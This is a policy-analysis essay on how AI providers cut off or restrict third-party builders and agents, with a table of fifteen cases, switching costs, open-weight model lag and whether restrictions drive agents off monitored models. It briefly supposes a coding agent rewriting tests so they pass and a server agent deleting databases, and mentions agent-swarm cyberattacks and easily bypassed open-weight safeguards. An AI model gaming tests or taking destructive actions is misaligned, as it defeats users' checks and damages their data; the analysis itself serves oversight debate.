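Google appears to publish no total. Google (2026) reported frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract its models, and said it had disabled associated accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group has also disabled attackers' "projects", the units through which builders use Google's API, so its enforcement does reach builders. One of these builders made Xanthorox, which was presented as a private AI for writing malware and phishing messages. It ran on a mix of commercial and open-source AI tools, according to Security Affairs' *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI for cyber recon and attacks*.

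None of the three companies has published how many API builders it has banned or how many agents it has stopped. The only way to study their reasons is through the cases that became public.

### Fifteen actions against builders

The table below lists publicly known cases since 2020 in which a provider took access away from a builder, a group of builders or a harness, or moved to do so. It leaves out standing rules, planned retirements and restrictions that applied from a model's launch.

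The table sorts the reasons providers gave into five categories. "Misuse" means the provider objected to a harmful use its rules already banned. "Agent safety" means the provider objected to what the product might do, without accusing anyone of harm. Where a provider gave several reasons, the table uses the one the provider called its main reason. If the provider didn't rank them, the category depends on what would have lifted the restriction.

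Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites legal, regulatory and security risks. An excluded company could regain access only by changing its owner, so the case falls under competition or distillation.

| Date | Provider | Target | Lever | Stated reason | Notice and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2021 | OpenAI | Project December | Revocation | Agent safety (possible misuse of chatbots) | Told to change or close; closed |
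| Jan 2025 | OpenAI | Builder of a voice-controlled rifle | Revocation | Misuse (weapons) | Ordered to stop; access ended |
| June 2025 | Anthropic | Windsurf | Supply cut | Competition or distillation (likely sale to OpenAI) | Under five days; restored to paying users in July |
| Aug 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Revocation | Competition or distillation (rival products) | Notice unknown; exception for evaluations |
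| Sept 2025 | Anthropic | Companies with majority owners in unsupported regions | Ownership rule | Competition or distillation (foreign control, copying) | ByteDance removed Claude from Trae |
| Sept 2025 | Anthropic | Espionage group's agent system | Account bans | Misuse (cyberattacks) | Banned during a ten-day investigation |
| Jan 2026 | Anthropic | OpenCode, Clawdbot and other harnesses | Client block | Capacity or cost (rate limits, support) | No known warning; mistaken bans lifted, block kept |
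| Jan 2026 | Anthropic | xAI staff using Cursor | Revocation | Competition or distillation (policy on major rivals) | No known warning; staff lost Claude in Cursor |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Accounts linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Account bans | Competition or distillation (copying) | Distillation continued |
| Feb 2026 | Google | OpenClaw users on Antigravity | Account restrictions | Capacity or cost (degraded service) | No warning; restored within days, rule kept |
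| By Feb 2026 | Google | Xanthorox | Account bans | Misuse (malware, phishing) | Linked accounts disabled |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic | OpenClaw on Claude subscriptions | Pricing | Capacity or cost (heavy usage) | Credit and refunds; effectively reversed in June |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | All users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Model withdrawal | Legal order (export controls) | About an hour; Fable 5 back on July 1 |
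| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Networks of suspected distillers | Account bans | Competition or distillation (copying) | Thousands of bans a week |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Cursor | Planned revocation, new models withheld | Competition or distillation (distrust of new owner) | 76 days; new agreement in December |

Seven of the 15 cases fall under competition or distillation, three under capacity or cost, three under misuse, one under a legal order and one under agent safety.

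The agent safety case, Project December, fits the category only loosely because its chatbots talked to visitors but didn't carry out tasks. In the 15 cases, no provider said it was restricting a kind of agent for being too new or too autonomous.

Some of the coding is debatable, especially for distillation, because providers also object that a copy may lack the original's safeguards. OpenAI tested part of this argument by training one version of a base model on a stronger model's full reasoning and another on the summaries and answers that users see. 新智元 reported that the version trained on the full reasoning generally scored much higher on cybersecurity tests. This is good evidence that hidden reasoning can pass on dangerous skills, but the comparison doesn't measure whether a copy loses the safeguards.

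It can also be unclear who did the copying. OpenAI linked people at Moonshot to part of the summer's activity but offered no hard evidence, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026).

Accepting the providers' argument would move the four cases that involved fear of copying (the ownership rule, the two sets of distillation bans and Cursor) to the safety side, giving eight of the 15 cases a safety reason. But none of those four would count as agent safety, because the provider objected to who was using the model or to what they would do with its outputs.

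The table therefore supports the third premise in a weak form, that providers sometimes restrict builders for safety reasons. It gives almost no support to the stronger form that pacing depends on, that providers hold back a new kind of agent until it is safer. The best evidence for that is two restrictions missing from the table, OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications and Anthropic's delay of Mythos Preview. But the review ended before most of today's agents existed, and the delay applied to a model rather than a kind of agent.

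### Enforcement that nobody reports

The table is a poor guide to how often providers act against misuse, because most of that enforcement is never publicized. OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3 by early 2022, yet the table has only one case from before 2025. People who lose an account for fraud rarely complain to a journalist. If just one in 10,000 of Anthropic's bans over six months in early 2026 had been for building a dangerous agent, there would have been 1,140 such cases. Misuse may well be a much more common reason for using the levers than competition.

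By contrast, disputes between famous companies are overrepresented. Windsurf, OpenAI, xAI and Cursor account for four of the 15 cases, and each would have made the news even if it had barely affected customers. Without them, misuse, capacity and distillation have three cases each. The misuse cases aren't a fair sample either, because providers choose which investigations to publish and have a reason to prefer those that make their safety teams look good.

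Neither bias explains well why the record contains so little pacing. A provider can ban a fraudster without anyone else noticing, but to delay a kind of agent, it has to restrict everyone who builds one, including honest companies that will ask what they did wrong and when they can launch. Even Anthropic's change to how OpenClaw users paid caused a public argument, so a general hold on, say, agents that start other agents would be very hard to hide.

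A provider could also slow third-party agents less visibly, by putting limits on autonomy into a large customer's private contract, turning down a builder's application for a restricted model, or training the model to refuse certain steps. Outsiders might then see only a product that launched late or an agent that kept stopping. This has probably happened in some cases, but it is unlikely to have affected most builders, who use the standard API on published terms.

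### Stopping a harmful user or slowing a kind of agent

Providers can fairly reply that banning people for cyberattacks, fraud or weapons is a safety use of their levers, not a purely commercial one, and that some of these people were running highly autonomous agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes two people in Hunan, apparently undergraduates, who ran swarms of agents against about 50 organisations and took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. In another case, a single subscriber used Claude to do the engineering work for a surveillance platform.

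If a provider can find the people who do harm, it doesn't need to delay everybody else's agents. Most builders are harmless, and a general delay would hold up their work for months to stop a few criminals who might ignore it anyway. This is a good reason to prefer bans to pacing where the danger comes from the user's intentions.

That reason is much weaker when the danger comes from the agent itself. Suppose several startups launch agents that manage companies' servers overnight, and one run in 1,000 ends with the agent deleting a customer's database by mistake. At 10,000 runs a night, customers would lose about ten databases nightly. The startups mean well and have broken no rule against fraud or malware, so a search for harmful users would find nobody to ban. The provider would have to restrict this kind of agent for everyone until someone fixed the fault.

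The two cases affected later builders differently. After Anthropic banned the espionage group, a security company could still have built a similar system and tested a client's network with permission. That is sensible, because Anthropic had objected to the attacks, not the design. Under the GPT-3 review, later builders also had to wait, even if their intentions were good.

Bans also tend to come later than a delay would. The students in Hunan had already taken the government agency's records by the time Anthropic published its findings. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp, so WhatsApp had noticed the activity first.

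A provider can use bans to slow somebody down on purpose. OpenAI says it bans networks of distillers to leave them with less data, higher costs and slower progress. But it is trying to delay the training of rival models, so it would not target someone building a risky new agent with no interest in copying its model.

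## How easily builders switch to another model

A builder who loses access to one model can look for another, so a provider acting alone can delay an agent only until the builder switches. Switching can take anywhere from a few seconds to most of a year, depending mainly on how the builder wrote the harness and whether another model is good enough.

### Moving a coding agent

Suppose a small company sells an agent that fixes bugs. The agent reads a bug report, searches the customer's code, edits some files, runs the tests and proposes the change to a person. The company built it on one closed model and now has to move it to another.

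Connecting the harness to the new model is the quickest part of switching. The developer changes the API address (the endpoint), the key and the model name. Many providers and hosts accept requests in the format that OpenAI's API made popular, so these changes often take only a few minutes.

Switching takes longer if the harness supports only one tool-call format. Anthropic's API puts a tool call inside the model's message and gives the arguments as structured data. OpenAI's returns the call as a separate item, with the arguments in a string that the harness has to parse. A developer can write a translation layer in a day or two. Jobs already running are harder to switch, because the new model can read the old conversation but not the old model's hidden reasoning. It may be simplest to restart them.

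Prompts are harder to translate because they tend to accumulate corrections for one model's habits. If the old model stopped too early, the prompt may tell it to keep going until every test passes. A more persistent model might follow the same instruction by rewriting the tests so that they pass. The company finds such problems only by watching the agent work, which can take days.

Caching affects the cost of the agent more than its behaviour. Suppose 80% of each request repeats earlier text, and the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has cached. The input then costs 28% of the full price (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). If the harness arranges its requests so that the new provider can't cache the repeated text, the company pays full price for the input, more than three times as much. This is usually easy to fix once somebody notices the higher bill.

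Testing the new model takes the longest, because builders have to write tests that resemble their customers' real bugs and work out why the model fails some of them. Running the tests is quick and cheap. Amplifying, which compares the costs of coding agents, lists a benchmark of 358 tasks on which Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, averaged nine minutes and $0.07 per task. At that rate, the whole set costs about $25 and takes about 54 hours of agent time, but a company can finish it in an afternoon by running tasks in parallel.

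Even with 358 tasks, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about six percentage points between the two models' scores if both pass about 80% of the tasks. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs, the company would need about 3,000 runs. A company in a hurry will probably skip these tests, so a sudden cutoff can leave customers with a less tested agent.

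Finally, the company has to accept the new provider's data terms. A startup can click to accept them in minutes. But a company that has promised its customers that nobody will store their code, or that the code will stay in Europe, may need a new contract and its customers' consent.

These are rough estimates for a small team:

| Step | Harness that already supports several models | Harness written for one model |
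|---|---|---|
| Endpoint, key and model name | Minutes | Minutes to hours |
| Tool format | Nothing to do | A day or two |
| Prompts | Hours to days | Days to weeks |
| Caching | Hours | Days |
| Tests | A day or two if good tests exist | Weeks if the team has to write them |
| Data terms | Nothing to do if customers have approved the provider | Minutes for a startup, weeks or months for a large customer's review |

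Builders can do most of the work of switching models before a provider restricts their access. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) advised developers to make sure their prompts, project rules, tools, tests, memory and agent workflows would survive the loss of one provider.

### Compatible interfaces and models tuned to a harness

Gateways remove much of the technical work of switching models. A builder who already uses the gateway OpenRouter can change models by editing one name, and OpenRouter translates the tool calls. It offers more than 400 models from over 80 providers, according to DualEntry's *The AI Model Wars Are Creating a Market for Routers*. Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter in August 2026.

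A gateway can't make two models behave alike, however. Providers increasingly train their models to work with particular tools. Anthropic trains Claude on the schemas it publishes for common tools, and OpenAI trains its coding models to edit files by writing patches in a specific format. If a harness gives a model an unfamiliar editing tool, more of its edits are likely to fail. A builder can add the editing tool each model was trained to use, but can't easily copy everything about Claude Code or Codex that the models learned to rely on.

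This gives providers a less visible way to keep agents in their own products. IDC expected managed access to OpenAI's strongest models to set Codex apart from other coding tools. An outside builder with full access to the same model might still get worse results.

Large builders can use the same method to become more independent. Cursor makes its Composer models by further training Chinese open-weight models on its own data. These models are tuned to Cursor's harness, and no provider can switch them off. Most builders have neither the data nor the researchers to do this, and the non-compete clauses in providers' terms limit what they can train on.

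### A formula for the delay

Suppose a provider cuts a builder off on date *t*. For each alternative model *j*, let *T*ⱼ be the date on which that model becomes good enough for the builder's agent, and let *m*ⱼ be the time the migration takes. The delay is then

*D* = min over *j* of [max(0, *T*ⱼ − *t*) + *m*ⱼ].

If no alternative is good enough yet, the builder waits for one and then migrates. The formula takes the minimum across alternatives because the builder will choose whichever one gets the agent running soonest.

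If an equally good rival model is already on sale and migration takes one week, the restriction delays the agent by one week. If the only alternative is an open-weight model that will need another six months to become good enough, the delay is about six months plus the week of migration.

Advance notice shortens the interruption, because the builder can migrate while the old model still works. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days, which is plenty for a one-week migration, so the agent need not stop. If the builder has to wait six months for an open-weight model, the same notice would cut the interruption from about 190 days to about 114. While it waits, the builder can also adapt its harness to an earlier version of that model, which leaves less work when the better version arrives.

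The formula also shows that the longer a provider takes to detect an agent, the less it can delay the builder. A model that is "six months behind" matches what the best closed models could do six months ago. If a provider releases a model that makes a new kind of agent possible, and restricts the agent that same day, the builder waits six months for an open-weight model that can run it. If the provider takes four months to notice the agent, the builder waits only two. After six months an open-weight model has caught up, and a restricted builder only has to migrate.

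The builder decides what is "good enough", and many agents don't need the best model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) matched usage on OpenRouter with a benchmark index. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but 90% of the tokens went through models that scored about 0.6 or less. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived, as Willison noted. For an agent like the one that handles refunds, several alternatives are probably good enough already, so a restriction would force its builder to migrate but do little other harm.

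### How far behind open-weight models are

No provider can withdraw an open-weight model, so builders could switch to one even if all the closed-model providers acted together against an agent. The providers could hold the agent back only as long as open-weight models lagged behind closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days between the first time a public closed model scored as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time, and the date the weights came out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which put it 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight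 model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The wait in the formula depends on which model the agent needs and when it loses access. An agent that needs a model as good as Fable 5.1 has had an open-weight alternative since November 4, so if it were cut off in December, its builder would have to migrate but not wait. An agent that needs Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 to Kimi's 337, has no such alternative yet. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, so if an open-weight model takes between 64 and 175 days to match it, the lags of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo at release, that model will arrive between January 12 and May 3, 2027. A builder who lost every comparable closed model on December 3 would then wait between 40 and 151 days before migrating.

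The wait also depends on which models a builder's customers will accept. Raschka found the leading Chinese model about three months ahead of the leading American one. A company that sells to a government agency may have to rule out Chinese models, in which case a restriction would delay it about three months longer.

Other measures show gaps of a similar size. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Its earlier estimate was three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete, a measure closer to what matters for agents. It calculated that closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. Mozilla thought either kind of model would do for tasks that take a person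 less than eight hours.

Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On narrow tasks it performed about as well as a closed model from February, but on long attacks against simulated networks it only matched one from the previous November. AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. Seven months is the better guide for agents, which have to carry a plan through many steps. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

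Benchmarks may understate the gap between open and closed models for builders. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores, but handled less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter for most of 2025. Builders who pass up that discount presumably see a weakness that the benchmarks don't measure, such as poor reliability over long jobs, or distrust the open models' makers. Either would mean that a builder restricted by a closed-model provider waits longer for an acceptable open model.

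Running the model is a smaller obstacle. A builder doesn't need to own the hardware, because many companies rent out access to open-weight models. OpenRouter listed 90 inference providers, including these hosts, by December 2025, up from 27 in late 2024. Fourteen open models were each available from at least ten of them. One host could refuse a builder, but it would be hard to get every host to refuse.

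### What usage data shows

Builders on OpenRouter change models often, as you would expect if switching only required editing a model name. The leading model usually stays on top for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60% of usage, and none of them had existed in February. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study, found that use of a new model grows quickly and settles within weeks.

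But much of this movement stays with one provider. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Demirer and colleagues compared usage over the 20 days before and after the release, so other events in that period could have affected the result. Still, the pattern fits the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, when Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter fell by only about 5%. Builders seem to prefer the nearest model in the same family, which often needs only small changes to the prompts. They lose that option if the provider cuts off their company instead of withdrawing a single model.

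Programmers have been especially loyal to Claude. *State of AI* (Aubakirova), OpenRouter's usage study, found that Anthropic received more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period it covered, and first fell below that share in the week of November 17, 2025. These customers could have switched models with almost no technical work, so they probably stayed because they thought Claude was better at programming.

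The venture capital firm a16z used the same data in *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect* and concluded that the customers who stay longest are often those who arrive first, because the new model solves a problem that no earlier one could. Later arrivals are more likely to try it casually and move on. If this is right, builders of new kinds of agents are among the customers who would find it hardest to switch. They chose the model because nothing else worked, so their *T*ⱼ is in the future. This strengthens the case for pacing, because a restriction would delay them much more than the average customer.

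Switching models is easier on OpenRouter than in many other settings. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) studies OpenRouter partly because builders there face comparable prices and relatively few technical obstacles. OpenRouter's customers are also disproportionately startups, and large companies with security reviews and long contracts probably switch more slowly.

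Demirer and colleagues studied firms that bought models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% to nearly 50% in the two years to mid-2025. But most of the firms using more than one sent over 90% of their usage to a single model, which the researchers took as a sign of experimentation.

The Azure figures don't directly measure dependence on a provider. Nearly all of the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so a firm that used two models may have had only one provider. A firm that also bought Claude from Amazon would appear in the data only as an OpenAI customer. The figures also end before many of today's agents existed.

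Claims that business customers have already protected themselves warrant some caution. The consultancy paper *Contested Ground* (2025) described business users as dealing with several providers at once, probably because they remembered being locked in by earlier technologies. But a company can truthfully say that it uses three models when two of them handle only a few test requests a month. If it loses the main one, it still has to do most of the work of migrating.

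### Adding a second model

A builder who switches models has to make the new one good enough for everything the agent does, usually under time pressure. If the builder adds a second model and keeps the first, the new one can start with a few easy jobs and take on more slowly as the builder compares results. The second model costs money to test and maintain even while the first is working well, so it is a kind of insurance.

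A second model protects a builder only if the builder keeps its setup for that model up to date. Suppose the bug-fixing company sends 5% of its jobs to a second model every day. It has working prompts and caching for that model and a contract with the provider, and its staff know which jobs the model fails. If the main provider cuts the company off, it can move the other 95% within hours, provided that the second provider's rate limits allow a twentyfold increase. If the company had instead tested the second model only once, a year ago, it would have a working API key but little of this preparation.

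Capacity limits can be the main obstacle to switching, as they were for Windsurf when its other hosts couldn't replace the capacity Anthropic had cut. A new customer's low spending cap can have the same effect. The formula's migration time should therefore include the time needed to get enough capacity, which may be harder for a large builder than changing the code.

Cursor had gone much further than most builders in letting users switch models. They could choose among models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI's successor, as well as Composer. Co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models accounted for 5% of user traffic. That is the clearest public figure on how much one builder depended on the provider that was cutting it off, but "traffic" could mean requests, tokens or sessions, and Truell had a reason to reassure customers.

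A small share of traffic can also come from a larger share of users. If 20% of Cursor's users had sent a quarter of their requests to OpenAI's models, the total would still be 5% of requests. Some of those users may have saved OpenAI's models for the hardest problems, or for checking another model's work. Cursor would still have had other models to offer after the cutoff, but a customer whose background agent depended on an OpenAI model would have had to migrate it.

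### What rivals offer

When a provider restricts a builder, competitors often help the builder switch because they see a chance to win customers. Windsurf's discounted Gemini, OpenCode's support for ChatGPT plans and Anthropic's promise of extra capacity for Cursor all followed another provider's restriction.

In May 2026, as Anthropic tightened its limits on outside agents, OpenAI made a free offer for Codex to attract customers who might leave Anthropic. Such an offer helps a third-party agent's users more than its developers. Someone who switches from OpenClaw running on Claude to Codex still has an agent, but OpenClaw's developers lose a user and still have to find another model for everyone who stays.

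OpenAI has also been more willing to let its subscriptions work in other companies' products. The software developer Reece (2026) pointed out in *More on Cursor* that a $20 OpenAI plan worked with OpenClaw and Apple's programming tool Xcode, but not with Cursor. Reece wanted a flat-rate subscription that people could use with any tool. That would make it easier to change tools, but a restricted builder would still depend on the provider, which could block the tool or end the plan.

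These offers are a problem for a provider that wants to pace agents alone. In each case an alternative was available within weeks, and sometimes the same day. None of the rivals announced that it would first check whether the incoming agents were safe. They had little reason to, because the restrictions were about capacity and competition. Rivals might respond differently to a safety restriction, though no public case has tested this. If Anthropic announced that a certain kind of agent kept deleting customers' databases, OpenAI might hesitate before advertising to that agent's users.

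### When several providers restrict at once

Suppose three closed models are equally good for an agent, migrating to any of them takes a week, and the best open-weight model is six months from matching them. If one or two providers restrict the agent, the builder loses only the week it takes to move to another provider. If all three do, the delay is about 27 weeks. Partial cooperation therefore achieves very little, and the provider that doesn't join gets all the customers.

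The number of providers that would have to join a restriction depends on how capable a model the agent needs. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024, and 453 active models. Getting all the developers to agree would be hopeless, but the OECD still called the market highly oligopolistic, and only a few companies make frontier models. In the ranking that Mozilla published in September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open-weight. A joint restriction could therefore matter for an agent that works only with the best models, but it would hardly matter for one that can run on the eighth-best model.

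The most direct way for providers to restrict the same agent would be to agree to do so, but competition law makes agreements about whom to supply risky. A government could also order them all to act, as one ordered Anthropic to act in June. Or each provider could independently adopt a published safety standard, which is legally safer, though each would be tempted to wait for the others to go first.

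Sharing information would be a weaker form of cooperation. Providers already exchange technical evidence about distillation, and they could do the same for dangerous agents while making their own decisions about what to block. To see what this might achieve, suppose a builder moves to a new provider each time it loses access. Each migration takes *m* days, and each new provider needs *d* days to find the agent and block it. The agent then runs for this share of the time:

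*d* / (*d* + *m*).

If a provider needs eight weeks to find the agent and the migration takes one week, the agent runs 89% of the time. If a warning from the previous provider cuts the search to one week, the agent runs half the time. With further warnings, the builder would also run out of alternative providers sooner. But a description of a new kind of agent would be vaguer than the account and payment details that identify distillers, and the next provider might flag many harmless builders.

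European law, by contrast, favours easier switching. If the EU's rules on leaving a cloud service cover model APIs, they could make some migrations cheaper, but they would do little for the slowest steps. A builder can export its conversations and stored files, but it can't transfer what it spent months learning about how one model behaves. The rules' two-month notice period is also longer than many of the migrations described here, so it would be little help to a builder that has just lost a model.

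Even if all closed providers agreed to act together, builders could still switch to open-weight models. A government could try to restrict those too, but Mozilla reported that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban might slow the release of new open-weight models, but any agent that works on Kimi K3.1 Pro today could keep using it.

### Do restrictions push agents out of sight?

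Once a builder moves an agent from a closed model to an open-weight one, the closed-model provider can no longer run classifiers on the agent's requests, warn the builder or ban the account. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that safeguards on open-weight models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access to the models. Restricting a dangerous agent could therefore make it more dangerous if the builder responds by switching to an open-weight model.

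Government oversight has a similar gap. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models so far.

Whether a restriction backfires depends on how many builders move and how much the monitoring was achieving. Suppose 100 agents of some kind would cause 20 serious incidents a year if nobody monitored them, and the provider's monitoring prevents half. Without a restriction, there are ten incidents. If the provider bans these agents and 30 of them move to an unmonitored model while the others wait, there are six. If 60 move, there are 12, and the ban has made things worse. In general, if monitoring prevents a share *c* of the incidents and a share *s* of the agents move, the restriction helps only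 if

*s* < 1 − *c*.

The objection is therefore strongest where monitoring works well. Providers have classifiers and investigators for cyberattacks, and they have caught some serious ones. If they prevented 90% of the harm from some kind of attack, a restriction would backfire once more than 10% of the attackers moved elsewhere. With a new kind of agent, the provider usually sees only individual requests and may not know what to look for. If it prevents just 10% of the incidents, a restriction helps unless more than 90% of the agents move.

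This calculation assumes that an agent is equally dangerous on either model, but a deliberate attack usually does less harm with a weaker one. The espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 could have used an unmonitored open-weight model but chose Claude Code, probably because Claude was better at the work. Limiting such attackers to a model six or seven months behind on cyber tasks gives defenders time to fix flaws, although AISI warned that this head start is shrinking.

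Switching to a weaker model can make accidents more likely. If an honest startup moves its server-management agent from a closed model to a less capable one, the agent keeps the same passwords and permissions but may misread more commands. The startup may also have skipped most of its tests to get customers back online. A longer notice period would reduce this risk, but it would also let the untested agent run longer on the original model.

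A provider could prevent many of these switches by setting milder conditions. For example, it could let an agent keep running as long as a person approves each deletion. Adding a confirmation step takes a day or two, while a well-tested migration takes weeks and may leave the builder with a worse model. Most honest builders would probably add the step and stay, unless a rival offered an equally good model without that requirement.
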